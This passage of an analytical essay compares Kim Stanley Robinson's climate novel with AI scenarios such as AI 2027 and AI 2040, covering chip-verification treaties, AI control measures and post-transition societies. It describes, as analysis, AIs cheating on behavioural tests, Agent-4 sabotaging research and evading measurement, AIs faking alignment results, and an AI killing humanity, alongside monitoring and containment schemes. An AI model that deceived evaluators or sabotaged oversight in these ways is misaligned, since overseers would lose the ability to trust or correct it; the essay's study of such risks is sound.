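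The bankers refuse at first. *Can the World's Bankers Really Save the Climate?* (Green, 2021) explains how the ministry pressures them. It plans a public credit union as an alternative to private banks, and it can ask friendly governments to give legislatures tighter control over central banks. Bankers who value their independence then have a selfish reason to cooperate. The coin's digital records also let governments trace money in tax havens, and one character advises the very rich to accept fifty million and walk away.

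### Sulphur, ice and land

After the heat wave, India's air force sprays sulphur dioxide high into the atmosphere without waiting for the bankers to act. The gas forms particles that reflect some sunlight back into space, which is how the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth. The particles fall out within a few years and the carbon dioxide remains, so spraying only delays the warming. The spraying also affects every country and might disrupt India's own monsoon.

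Critics of the method worry that if countries sprayed for decades while still burning coal, a sudden halt would release all the hidden warming at once. Robinson accepts that this is possible but complains that people treat the worst plan as the normal one. But that plan is also the most convenient one for a government that doesn't want to close its coal mines, so the worry is hard to dismiss.

In Antarctica, meltwater under the ice helps glaciers slide into the sea. Crews in the novel drill through the ice and pump the water out, so the ice settles onto rock and slows. Robinson thought this idea was new until he found that *Nature* had published a version in 2018. In Matey's interview *Kim Stanley Robinson* (2026), he pointed to a natural precedent, the Kamb Ice Stream, which nearly stopped over a century ago, probably after the water beneath it drained elsewhere. He admitted that it isn't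 clear the pumping is physically possible.

The novel's land reform covers wildlife and ownership. Robinson takes up the *Half Earth* plan, which would protect half the planet for other species, though he prefers a mixture of rules over emptying the land of people. India copies reforms from its own states of Kerala and Sikkim, and Namibia's government gives mines to the workers. A commenter on Green's essay quotes the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who asks what stops real countries from doing the same. Robinson replied to Táíwò that inequality left over from colonialism still shapes everything, and that the Paris Agreement could fail as the League of Nations did.

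### Violence offstage

A group called the Children of Kali forms after the heat wave and starts killing people it blames for climate change. Attackers also use drones to bring down dozens of planes in one day, and many people stop flying. Mary's deputy, Badim, runs a secret unit called the Black Wing inside the ministry.

Robinson never reveals what the Black Wing did. In *To Capture the Present Moment, You Either Write Historical Fiction or Science Fiction* (Lykkeberg, 2025), he says he wanted readers to imagine being in charge of it and ask what they would authorise. The blogger Belle Waring noticed that this makes the book two novels, one about what Mary achieves legally and a hidden one about what Badim may have done. Robinson was pleased that she saw this and conceded that the arrangement "could be seen as merely evasive".

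Robinson's own view is less open than the book's. After finishing the novel, he read Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* and came to think he should have added chapters separating sabotage from murder. He told Lykkeberg that breaking machines that ruin the planet may be a duty, but that murder is always wrong and counterproductive.

The missing information makes the novel harder to use as a model. Mary's bankers may have agreed because the coin was a good idea, because they feared new laws, or because somebody was killing people like them. A reader who wants the coin but not the killings can't tell from the story whether the bankers would have agreed without them.

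### Utopia as something people keep doing

A character in Robinson's 1990 novel *Pacific Edge* argues that utopia is "the process of making a better world" rather than a perfect end product, and that this process has no end. *The Ministry for the Future* is built on that definition. Robinson said in his *Response* that he wanted to describe a process, led by India, in which popular movements and central banks both had to succeed.

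His standards for utopia had fallen by then. He told Bourke, in *Kim Stanley Robinson* (2019), that avoiding a mass extinction would now be enough. But he still finds utopias more interesting to write than dystopias. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction* (2026) quotes him saying that dystopias "quickly become boring" because people already know that things will go wrong if nothing changes. He wants a better future that looks "plausible at every point along the way", a demanding standard for a book this long.

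Robinson sees a little of this process in real life. In 2026 he described the annual UN climate conference to Matey as a utopian space that appears somewhere for two weeks each year and then vanishes. He thought it was both flawed and important, because its promises matter less than what legislatures, central banks and energy companies do afterwards.

The novel ends without a grand settlement. Carbon dioxide is falling but still far above its old level. Frank has died and Mary has retired, so other people will have to carry on the work. Mary is getting to know an airship captain, and in the last scene she is out in Zurich during carnival. The book closes with the idea that there is no such thing as fate.

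### Do bankers save the world too easily?

Green praises Robinson for seeing that the climate problem is partly about extreme wealth, but thinks he replaces one set of experts with another. In her view, the coin appeals to central bankers because it avoids democratic politics. She finds no mass movement in the book and quotes a character who says people at demonstrations "party and go home".

Robinson answered that bankers can't save the climate and that his novel doesn't claim they do. He listed thirteen chapters, about one in eight, that contain mass action, including strikes, student debt protests, demonstrations in China and a month-long takeover of Paris. Green was therefore wrong to say the novel has none. But the list also includes a kidnapping at Davos and an organised animal stampede, and it doesn't address her other complaint, that Robinson skips the fights inside national politics.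 Persuading a hundred bankers wouldn't overcome opposition to closing coal mines, which, as one of Green's commenters pointed out, often comes from miners and their towns.

Henry Farrell, who edited the seminar *The Ministry of the Future* (2021), thought that markets and technocracy dominate the novel's world. Robinson, who dislikes markets, eventually accepted a version of this view in which technocracy defeats them. He reasoned that the coin lets governments decide where money goes, whereas markets would send it wherever profits are highest.

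Others think the recovery is too smooth. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called the novel "ludicrously unrealistic" and said Robinson chooses the most optimistic political outcome at every turn. EcoEquity's admiring review, *Kim Stanley Robinson’s “The Ministry for the Future”* (2020), finds him slightly too hopeful about controlling the climate's tipping points. Robinson admitted that the story is hard to believe, but replied that governments have already made some of the promises in the novel by signing the Paris Agreement.

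Fukuyama's complaint is at least partly right, because central banks, India and the glacier crews all succeed. But the recovery doesn't require all three. Without the glacier pumping, the seas would rise faster, but carbon dioxide could still fall.

### What would carry over to AI

Nobody seems to have proposed an AI version of the novel by name, so judging how well its structure would transfer requires analysis.

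The weak agency would transfer easily to a novel about AI. An official with a small budget could visit AI companies, courts and defence ministries, and readers would learn what each could do. The chip industry could play the part of the central banks because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. *AI 2040* bases its treaty on that fact. An AI version of Mary could therefore get quite far by persuading a small number of people, and critics could repeat Green's objection.

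Having many narrators would help even more, since *AI 2027* and *Manna* each show mostly one side. A story could include a laid-off analyst, a chip inspector and the manager who bought the system, each speaking for five pages. But an eyewitness looking back ten years later has survived and can speak freely, so eyewitness accounts reveal part of the ending. They would suit a story about a slow loss of influence better than the race ending of *AI 2027*, which leaves no human witnesses.

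The novel's pattern of setback and recovery would work only in some AI stories. Robinson's characters can try again after twenty million people die because climate damage leaves most institutions standing. A failed law can likewise lead to a better one in a story about gradual job losses, but people would have no second attempt after a hostile superintelligence won.

The carbon figure would be the hardest element to replace. A tonne of carbon dioxide traps about the same amount of heat whoever emits it, and scientists in rival countries measure the same concentration in the air. The nearest AI equivalent is probably computing power, since inspectors can count chips. But chips get more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms tripled what a chip could do each year (a rate chosen for illustration), a fixed stock of chips would do 243 times as much after five years. In a novel, the danger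 could therefore grow enormously even if the world bought no new chips.

Counting chips also can't show whether an AI shares its makers' goals. Tests of behaviour might, but an AI that understands the test can cheat, as Agent-5 does. The novel's oil companies and petrostates, which plan and profit from carbon dioxide, have clear equivalents in AI. But the novel has no equivalent of Agent-4, because carbon dioxide itself can't plan to evade measurement or wait until the ministry loses interest.

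Robinson told the podcast host McKinnon that an AI asked about its plans may draw on science fiction and answer that it wants to take over the world. Fiction about AI may therefore directly influence the systems it describes, unlike fiction about the climate.

Climate change and AI also differ in how much people already know about the solution. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* finds the two debates strikingly alike and describes climate change as a case where fixes exist but policy is a mess. Robinson told Matey that clean energy is now cheaper than fossil fuel, so the game "has been won" but isn't over. Falling prices help Mary's side, but in AI they mostly help whoever wants to build faster, and no one yet has a reliable method of alignment. An AI version would need a research plot alongside the political one, and the research might fail.

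### Partial counterparts

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that wrote the five AI scenarios, has the most direct link to Robinson, but its scenarios don't borrow the novel's form. Its *The future, accelerated* calls him a major source of inspiration and notes that the think tank's founders launched it a year after the novel appeared. In a conversation at the Centre's 2024 conference, Robinson suggested that AI could help citizens write policy proposals together, though bad leaders might "pervert it from the top".

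*Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (Wagner, 2022) is closer in plot to Robinson's novel. Wagner wrote the story for a worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. In it, some countries adopt better ways of making decisions, such as *futarchy*, which uses betting markets to predict which policies will work. They grow faster, rivals copy them, and the improved governments recognise the alignment problem and cooperate to solve it. As in Robinson's novel, institutions have to improve before they can deal with the danger. But the same competition for growth would give every country a reason to build AI quickly, and the reforms would have to spread before that happened.

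*Survival without dignity* is a comic story in which existing rules slow AI down more or less by accident. AIs apply for American work visas, which the law limits to 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for applicants with master's degrees. The AIs can do the coursework by 2025 but need another three years to get through the application websites. Lawyers then argue over whether an AI that works as both a software engineer and a designer counts as one employee or two.

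## AI 2040: a transition written as a recommendation

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments deliberately slow AI development. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project puts its arrival in 2030 without the agreement.

The team wrote *AI 2027* by asking what would happen next. For *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation, the team assumed that the American government would choose well, and then had to predict how other countries, acting in their own interest, would react. In the scenario, the government still carries out the plan "imperfectly and only in the nick of time", after several frightening demonstrations of what AI can do.

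In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new government adopts one of five plans. Zvi Mowshowitz lists them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The scenario describes the first at length and the others briefly.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together |
| B | Sabotages other countries' projects to gain time |
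| C | Uses up its lead over its rivals, roughly as in *AI 2027* |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts AI development down |

### Finding the chips

China signs the deal partly because its leaders share American worries about social upheaval and losing control of AI. China is also behind in AI, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Since neither country trusts the other, each has to be better off under the deal even if the other cheats as much as it can, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

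The two governments first take control of new chips by telling the few factories that make them to supply only licensed customers. Then they look for existing chips. The biggest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce. Inspectors find most of the other chips through sales records. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country moves its chips to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors and monitoring equipment can check what the chips are doing.

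The monitoring equipment isn't ready yet, but Alexander expects it to take only a year or two to develop. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre. Each country would still regulate its own companies, while the others checked.

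That leaves 1.5% of the chips. Suppose China hides all of them and uses them to build a military superintelligence. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the computing power would take about six times as long, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds down to 1.5% of the power, an explosion that would otherwise last a year would last about 26 years, or between 10 and 44 years across Larsen's range. This fits the team's conclusion that a secret project would need more than a decade, but Larsen says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still quite uncertain.

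The agreement relies on a threat as well as inspections. Under *mutually assured compute destruction*, each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed, so neither could expect to win the race that followed.

### Raising the ceiling

In 2029, the two countries stop training new models but keep using the ones they have. Most other countries have joined them in a consortium by 2030, according to ITmedia's *Avoiding AI-caused ruin requires a US-China agreement* (2026), an article in Japanese. The other members get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules.

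Training then resumes under a shared limit on how capable AIs can be. The United States and China raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies still build the models and sell their services, but they must work in monitored data centres and publish their research. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. By about 2035 the best AIs match the most brilliant people, and the limit stays at that level until 2039.

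AI 2040 has 60 million AI agents running all day in 2033 at 20 times human speed, according to a passage quoted in Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. They do as much thinking as 1.2 billion people who never sleep. ITmedia reports that by 2035 in the scenario, AIs do about 85% of all work and the economy is growing by about 100% a year. About 60% of American adults have jobs today. If AIs took over 85% of those jobs and no new ones appeared, about 9% of adults would still have paid work.

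The government pays everyone a basic income called a *citizen's dividend*. According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend rises with the amount of computing power because most other things are getting cheaper so quickly. The dollar figures account for the falling prices.

A 64-fold rise in two years means the dividend doubles every four months. Paying about 340 million people $1.6 million each would take $544 trillion a year, about eighteen times what the American economy produces now. The economy would have to double more than four times by 2035 to cover the dividend, even if the government took all of its output. ITmedia and Webull both put the 2035 payment at about $1 million, which would need an economy eleven times as large as today's. The lower figure fits better with the AI Futures Project's economic model, in which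 world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That averages 70% a year, which would make an economy about fourteen times as large in five years. The comparison is rough because the adjustment for falling prices matters so much.

Mowshowitz finds the economic forecasts too optimistic, but he thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower. That seems right, since the agreement on chips doesn't depend on fast growth.

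### Ten years with AIs nobody quite trusts

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers have a few months to solve alignment. In *AI 2040*, they have most of a decade and a huge number of AIs to help them. But these AIs may have the wrong goals, and researchers have to get honest work out of them before anyone can check what their goals are.

The team's answer for this period is *control*, which means arranging things so that an AI can't do much harm even if it tries. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying an AI's weights over them would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives. AIs from rival companies and countries watch each other and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers create some misaligned AIs under strict conditions to test how well these AIs can hack or manipulate. If an AI makes progress towards escaping, people are ready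 to bargain with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

Researchers can also read what the AIs are thinking. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain switches to neuralese because it makes Agent-3 more capable. Under a shared limit on capability, a company has much less to gain from such a switch, so the AIs keep reasoning in words.

None of this would contain a superintelligence, so the limit on AI capability stays at the level of the best humans. The first research task is to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do alignment research without faking the results. After that, the AIs can put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they replace today's AI methods with more mathematical ones that let people prove things about an AI's goals. Meanwhile, people argue about whether AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on their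 own.

Around 2040, governments hand what Alexander calls the *sovereignty layer* to aligned AIs. The president still makes everyday decisions, but the AIs control the nuclear missiles and refuse to go along with a coup or an order to launch for no reason. Superintelligence follows soon after.

Alexander says the last step comes so quickly only for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that long. The year in the title is therefore partly a storytelling choice, as it was in *AI 2027*. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped criticise drafts of the plan, wanted to remove all the dates so that readers would concentrate on the details. Mowshowitz thought critics would then have complained about the missing dates. Ngo also wanted a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the *AI 2040* team does too.

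### What scenario scrutiny turned up

The AI Futures Project uses a method it calls *scenario scrutiny*, which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds. The group believes most AI policies fail this test, because the writer finds that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed or has side effects its supporters hadn't mentioned. It also thinks people rarely test their own proposals this way because they might not like the result.

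A scenario that recommends signing a treaty with China also has to say whether the treaty still holds the following year. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years by Alexander's count. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the team's own estimate that Plan A's agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

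This estimate explains why Plan A moves so quickly. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement would have a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good shape and about a 4% chance (0.52^5) of lasting fifty. The real risk might fall as inspectors and officials got used to working together. But better technology also limits the time available, because once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, counting the chips in giant data centres no longer protects anyone. Plan A therefore requires alignment research to finish within a decade or two.

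Writing out the middle years also revealed that uneven growth could break the agreement. Suppose the American and Chinese economies start at the same size, and then America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, America's economy would be about nine times as large as China's ((2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3), and America could easily build an army to match. China would see this coming and might leave the agreement while it still could. So the team added another rule, restricting AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the countries monitor.

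Readers have continued the exercise. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada in 2030, especially if the reason was that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz didn't think getting their consent would be especially hard if Canada made enough money from the data centres. Nobody would notice this sort of problem in a one-page summary of the plan.

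Larsen would like other people's proposals to go through the same process. His candidates include a single international laboratory, a treaty limiting each country's stock of chips, and strict regulation at home before any deal with China. Until someone writes those stories, Plan A's weaknesses will be easier to see than those of the alternatives.

### Dividing up space

In the epilogue, the superintelligences help human governments decide who gets the rest of the universe. The team kept this out of the main text to avoid putting off policymakers. Each person receives a ticket worth, on average, about one ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach. People can sell their tickets, and auctions help settle who gets how many galaxies. Owners can't practise slavery or torture anywhere, though the team admits superintelligences might have to work out what those words cover.

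The market for tickets may not work as intended. If everybody suddenly owns a ten-billionth of the universe, there may not be enough money on Earth to buy tickets from more than a small minority of people, even at a price that seems absurdly low. Religious or political groups could also ask their AIs to keep them faithful forever, then spread the same beliefs across millions of galaxies. Defenders reply that letting people live differently has worked better than fighting over whose values should win. That is a good argument about neighbouring countries, but it relies on people being able to leave, and the epilogue doesn't spell out a right to leave.

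The team offers these rules as an illustration. It thinks trustworthy superintelligences could probably design something better, but it wanted to describe a concrete arrangement instead of ending the story at the handover.

### Would any government do it?

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy needs. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

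The team doesn't claim that the change is likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, while Friedman reports estimates of 3% to 15% from individual authors. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the plan in place, which he calls "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Combining his estimate with the range from Rodriguez and Cox gives a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

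Kokotajlo's defence is that people should recommend what would be good, even if their audience probably won't listen. He also thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Someone who accepts both estimates should want to try the plan even if it is unlikely to succeed, as long as a failed attempt doesn't make things worse.

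The assumption of American wisdom has to extend beyond one brave president. The agreement has to survive at least two more presidential elections before 2040, and Congress has to create the dividend and keep raising it. AI 2040 explains this by predicting that AIs will get very good at forecasting and that voters and politicians will learn to trust their advice. Readers can reasonably doubt that prediction, because voters have often disbelieved good advice from experts.

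### Why leave the companies in private hands?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies. The law already gives it strong emergency powers over industry, and the companies are unpopular. If candidates in 2028 compete to sound tough on AI, the one who promises a takeover has the simplest message. The reader also doubted that a government could believe superintelligence was coming and still leave it to private firms.

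The political prediction seems reasonable to me, and it points to a real gap in a story that is meant to follow incentives. But nationalisation wouldn't necessarily end the agreement with China, since inspectors can count the chips in a government data centre as easily as in a private one. The greater danger is that the government would merge the companies and make their research secret, as it might with a weapons programme. One small group would then control the most powerful AIs. In AI 2040, dozens of competing companies are supposed to prevent this outcome, the one the team fears most after extinction.

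### Should everyone see the research?

Kokotajlo told the *Washington Post* that he expects AI companies to dislike publishing their research, according to tportal's Croatian article *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. Other people worry that a secret project with few chips could copy every published discovery, and that a clever enough discovery might make a dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. Nobody can withdraw a method once it is public, so this part of the plan would be very hard to reverse.

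*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that openness helps regulators write more precise rules and makes it harder for a few people to gather power. To limit what copycats can learn, the consortium also tries to improve AIs mainly by using more chips, and less by finding better algorithms, because a hidden project could copy an algorithm from a paper but would still need a data centre.

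That solution makes another problem worse. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoffs, points out that the world keeps building chips, which he calls "dry tinder", and only the rules stop companies from using them all to speed up AI research. If the agreement broke down in 2036, the race would restart with far more computing power than in 2029. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to deal with this, but it would have to work during a crisis. Larsen suggests limiting the number of chips instead, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce.

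### Would a longer halt be safer?

Nate Soares of MIRI calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people who have spent years preparing for it are unlikely to accept this. He prefers Plan S, a full shutdown.

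The team is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Plan A at least gives people new medicines and a large income while they wait, so voters have a reason to keep it going. A long halt would also make cheating more rewarding, because a secret project that improved slowly for twenty years could overtake everyone who had stopped. Supporters of a halt can answer that governments could also close chip factories, so any later race would start slowly. Larsen lists an indefinite halt among the plans that might compete with his own.

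The two sides may not have to choose in 2029. Soares thinks attempting Plan A could produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. The inspectors and monitored data centres would already be in place, and governments would only have to stop raising the limit. But they would have to do so while AIs were curing diseases and the dividend was doubling every few months. The only evidence from the researchers asking them to stop might be an alignment method that kept failing.

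## How much the works say about the world afterwards

In a defence of *AI 2040* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that when anyone proposes an AI policy, people should ask whether that person has "a vision for where all of this ends up". He also complained that most people can't picture AI going well at all. His question is useful for novelists and forecasters too, since they may spend their effort on the upheaval and hurry through the world that follows.

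### Five questions about the later world

A reader can test this suspicion by asking five questions about the last world each work describes.

1. Who governs?
2. How do people get an income?
3. What do they do with their days?
4. What standing do the AIs have, meaning what power they hold and whether anyone owes them anything?
5. How can people change the arrangement if they come to dislike it?

An answer is *full* if a reader could explain the arrangement to somebody else and say how it affects an ordinary person, even if the answer is unattractive or hard to believe. It is *partial* if the writer names the arrangement but leaves out something a resident would need to know. It is *absent* if the reader has to guess.

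| Work | Who governs | Income | Daily life | Standing of AIs | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manna* | Partial: nine principles (orientation) | Full: 1,000 credits a week (orientation) | Full: Burt's virtual worlds, Jacob's village (closing chapters) | Partial: they serve people and have strict morals (Linda on Vertebrane) | Partial: "Better and better" (orientation) |
| *Accelerando* | Partial: families and tribes ("Survivor") | Partial: free food and housing ("Elector") | Partial: family life near a brown dwarf ("Survivor") | Full: they hold the inner solar system ("Curator", "Elector") | Absent: people can only flee ("Elector") |
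| *AI 2027*, race | Full: Consensus-1 (2030) | Full: nobody is left to need one (2030) | Full: creatures approving of research (2035 scene) | Full: they own everything (2030) | Full: nobody can (2030) |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Partial: a world government under American control (2030) | Partial: a basic income (2029) | Partial: some people settle space (last scene) | Partial: they obey the committee (2028) | Absent: democracy may or may not survive (2030) |
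| *AI 2040* | Full: people set policy, AIs control the use of force (2040) | Full: the dividend (2033–2035) and tickets to space (epilogue) | Partial: few people have jobs (2035) | Partial: final authority (2040) | Partial: people keep control of policy (2040), but ownership of space may be permanent (epilogue) |
| *The Ministry for the Future* | Full: existing governments and central banks (throughout) | Partial: carbon coins alongside ordinary pay (the coin chapters) | Partial: Mary's retirement (last chapters) | Absent | Full: a stocktake every five years (the Paris Agreement chapters) |

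Of the 30 answers, 12 are full, 15 are partial and three are absent. These marks are judgements, and another reader could mark several of them differently. The marks for *Accelerando* are the least certain. If Stross is right that the survivors are simulations run by the robot cat, Aineko, then the cat governs them and their family life is fake. The table instead follows the way most people seem to read the text.

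Writers are worst at explaining how people could change the arrangement. Apart from the race ending, only Robinson's novel gives a full answer, and two of the other four endings give none.

The works also say little about what people might owe the AIs. In a note to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says that whether the AIs are sentient doesn't matter for the story. That is reasonable for the plot, since Agent-4 would sabotage the same research either way. But sentience matters a great deal for judging the slowdown ending, in which huge numbers of AIs work for a committee. If these AIs can suffer, that world may contain billions of mistreated workers whom the cheerful last scene doesn't mention.

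### Counting pages and chapters

A cruder test is how much of each work comes after the decisive change. The result depends heavily on which change you pick, so the next table shows the share after the arrival of superintelligence and the share after the start of the last settled arrangement. No reliable word counts are available, so the shares are of dated chapters for *AI 2027*, pages for *Accelerando* and ordinary chapters for *Manna*. These are rough substitutes, since chapters vary in length. The shares exclude notes and appendices.

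| Work | After superintelligence arrives | After the last arrangement begins |
|---|---|---|
| *Manna* | Not applicable | About half, from Jacob's departure for Australia |
| *Accelerando* | About 39%, from the start of the part called "Singularity" | About 11%, "Survivor" only |
| *AI 2027*, race | 3 of 20 chapters (15%), from 2028 | Part of one chapter (under 5%), from the killing in mid-2030 |
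| *AI 2027*, slowdown | 9 of 30 chapters (30%), from May 2028 | Part of one chapter (about 3% at most), from the world government of about 2030 |

The page counts for *Accelerando* come from the contents list of a free electronic edition that Stross allowed, which gives the page where each story starts. The first eight stories fill 248 pages, an average of 31, and the table uses that average as the length of "Survivor". Even if "Survivor" is as long as "Curator", the longest of the eight, its share of the book is only about 15%.

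There are no figures for *The Ministry for the Future* and *AI 2040*, because Robinson's novel has no single decisive change to count from, and the AI Futures Project spreads its account of the world afterwards across the main text of *AI 2040*, an epilogue and supplements.

Most of these shares are low, but that is weak evidence of neglect, because most of a transition narrative by definition comes before the end. The shares are also a poor measure of how much a reader learns. The race ending answers all five questions in part of a chapter, while the slowdown ending continues for nine chapters after superintelligence arrives without fully answering any of them.

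### When nobody is left

A writer can describe extinction completely in one sentence. Once Consensus-1 has killed everyone, there are no incomes or elections to explain. The AI Futures Project could have left out the engineered creatures in their offices without leaving anything about society unexplained, though the creatures do illustrate Agent-4's goals.

The checklist therefore favors works that end in disaster. A writer whose characters survive has to account for billions of people who want different things, which takes more than a paragraph. Without the race ending, only seven of the remaining 25 answers (28%) are full.

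Even the race ending looks complete only because the questions are mostly about people. It leaves open whether the compromise behind Consensus-1 still holds in 2035 and what happens if it doesn't, which a reader who cared about the AIs might want to know.

### A good society without a history

Brain describes ordinary life after the transition in more practical detail than the others, enough for readers to draw up a household budget. For example, someone who spends 500 of their 1,000 weekly credits on housing can buy 83 outfits like Cynthia's with the rest. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a basic income but gives no such detail about it.

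The checklist doesn't cover the founding of Brain's society, which *Manna* rushes through, because that belongs to the transition. The second half of the story has plenty about the end state and little about how anyone reached it, which is the opposite of the suspected fault.

The two gaps are related, though. Residents must accept the nine principles to enter, and the principles don't include a rule for amending them. If most residents came to hate "nothing is anonymous", a reader wouldn't know what they should do. An account of who drafted the principles and who objected would probably have helped.

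### Ending while things are still changing

By the last chapters of Robinson's novel, people can expect the next decade to work much like the current one. Governments take stock every five years, argue about the results, and change the targets through a settled routine. In that sense the novel has an end state, though someone could reasonably disagree because Mary's successors still have decades of work ahead.

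A reader who rejects this can leave the novel out of the table. The remaining works, *Manna*, *Accelerando*, the slowdown ending and *AI 2040*, have five full answers out of 20 between them, and none of the five is about how to change the arrangement. Robinson's later world has no AIs, but that isn't really a fault, because he was writing about the climate.

### Answers in the epilogue

*AI 2040* covers control of the nuclear missiles in the main scenario and ownership of the galaxies only in the epilogue. The details of how it divides up space are in a supplement, which the AI Futures Project lists under "Speculative Analysis", separately from the policy supplements.

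The line between human and AI authority is also a little unclear. Alexander mentions only the nuclear missiles, but ITmedia's summary of the same scenario has the AIs taking control of infrastructure as well. An AI that runs the power grid may often have to decide whether a dispute is about policy or survival.

Alexander's summary is vague about daily life. Diseases get cured, social ills end, and "probably there are flying cars or some similarly cool inventions." He refers readers to the sections on 2033 to 2037 for more. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the scenario, like most science fiction, to make the future easier to understand and relate to than the real one would be. If that is right, a fuller account of daily life would score higher on the checklist without being a better forecast.

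The epilogue's treatment of ownership has drawn more criticism. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post, objects that people can sell their claims to galaxies for assets on Earth. Whoever is rich when AGI arrives could then own much of the universe forever. The post treats this as a matter of life and death, because a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy can keep a mind running. The owner of a single galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner. (This assumes that the richer owner spends everything on staying alive, instead of sharing it with descendants.)

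The post's remedies include banning the sale of these claims and allocating everything within 1,000 light years now, leaving each further shell, also 1,000 light years thick, for a later round. If matter filled space evenly, the next shell would hold seven times as much as the first region, which would hold only a thousandth of everything within 10,000 light years. Later generations would therefore allocate nearly everything. A commenter pointed out that people might win the later rounds by cloning themselves, and the post's writer replied that clones could count as one person.

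The AI Futures Project did consider the problem. According to the post, the supplement tentatively suggests a waiting period before people can sell, and a schedule that would release 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The table therefore lists *AI 2040* as having a partial answer rather than none.

Distance makes any later change harder. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research group Forethought, notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. No central government could punish the attack in time. One solution, which gives the paper its title, is to send a superintelligent guard with every spacecraft. But the guards would enforce the rules they left home with, and an amendment could take millions of years to reach them.

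In the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors wrote that by that point people should in practice mostly hand these problems to the AIs. This leaves open what the AIs would choose. The author conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy for this job may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

### How far the suspicion holds

If a full answer counts as one point and a partial answer as half, the race ending scores 5 out of 5. *Manna* and *AI 2040* score 3.5, *The Ministry for the Future* 3, *Accelerando* 2.5 and the slowdown ending 2. By this count, only the slowdown ending clearly gives little detail about the world afterwards, and *Accelerando* is a borderline case.

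For every ending in the table, the writers give at least a partial answer to four of the five questions about the later world. But when people are still alive at the end, the writer usually names an arrangement without explaining how it would work for them. The slowdown ending has a world government and a basic income, but readers can't tell whether people could vote against the government or live comfortably on the income.

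Five works are too few to show a pattern across the genre. I suspect that shorter stories include less about the world afterwards. Gwern's, for example, has nothing under its last headings.

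## Why the end state is often left thin, and what that costs

Scenario writers have given three reasons for leaving the later world vague. They say that they know less about later years, that a strange ending might put off the people they want to persuade, and that somebody wiser should make the big decisions. There may also be two unstated reasons. A settled world may have no plot, and co-authors may agree on how to get through the transition but not on what they want afterwards.

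### Errors that build up

Each period in a scenario depends on the one before, so a mistake about 2027 carries over into every later year. A writer who stops once the next step is no better than a guess will give the end state little space.

The AI Futures Project says its uncertainty grows in this way after 2026. In its story, AIs take about a year to go from research engineer to better than anyone at everything. The team allowed for this happening up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. At the start of 2030, the world might therefore have had superhuman AI for nearly three years, or might not have it yet.

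The team calls its project "an impossible task". It compares predicting superhuman AI to predicting how a third world war would go, though AI has even less precedent. The team still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, just as it is for the American military to game out a war over Taiwan.

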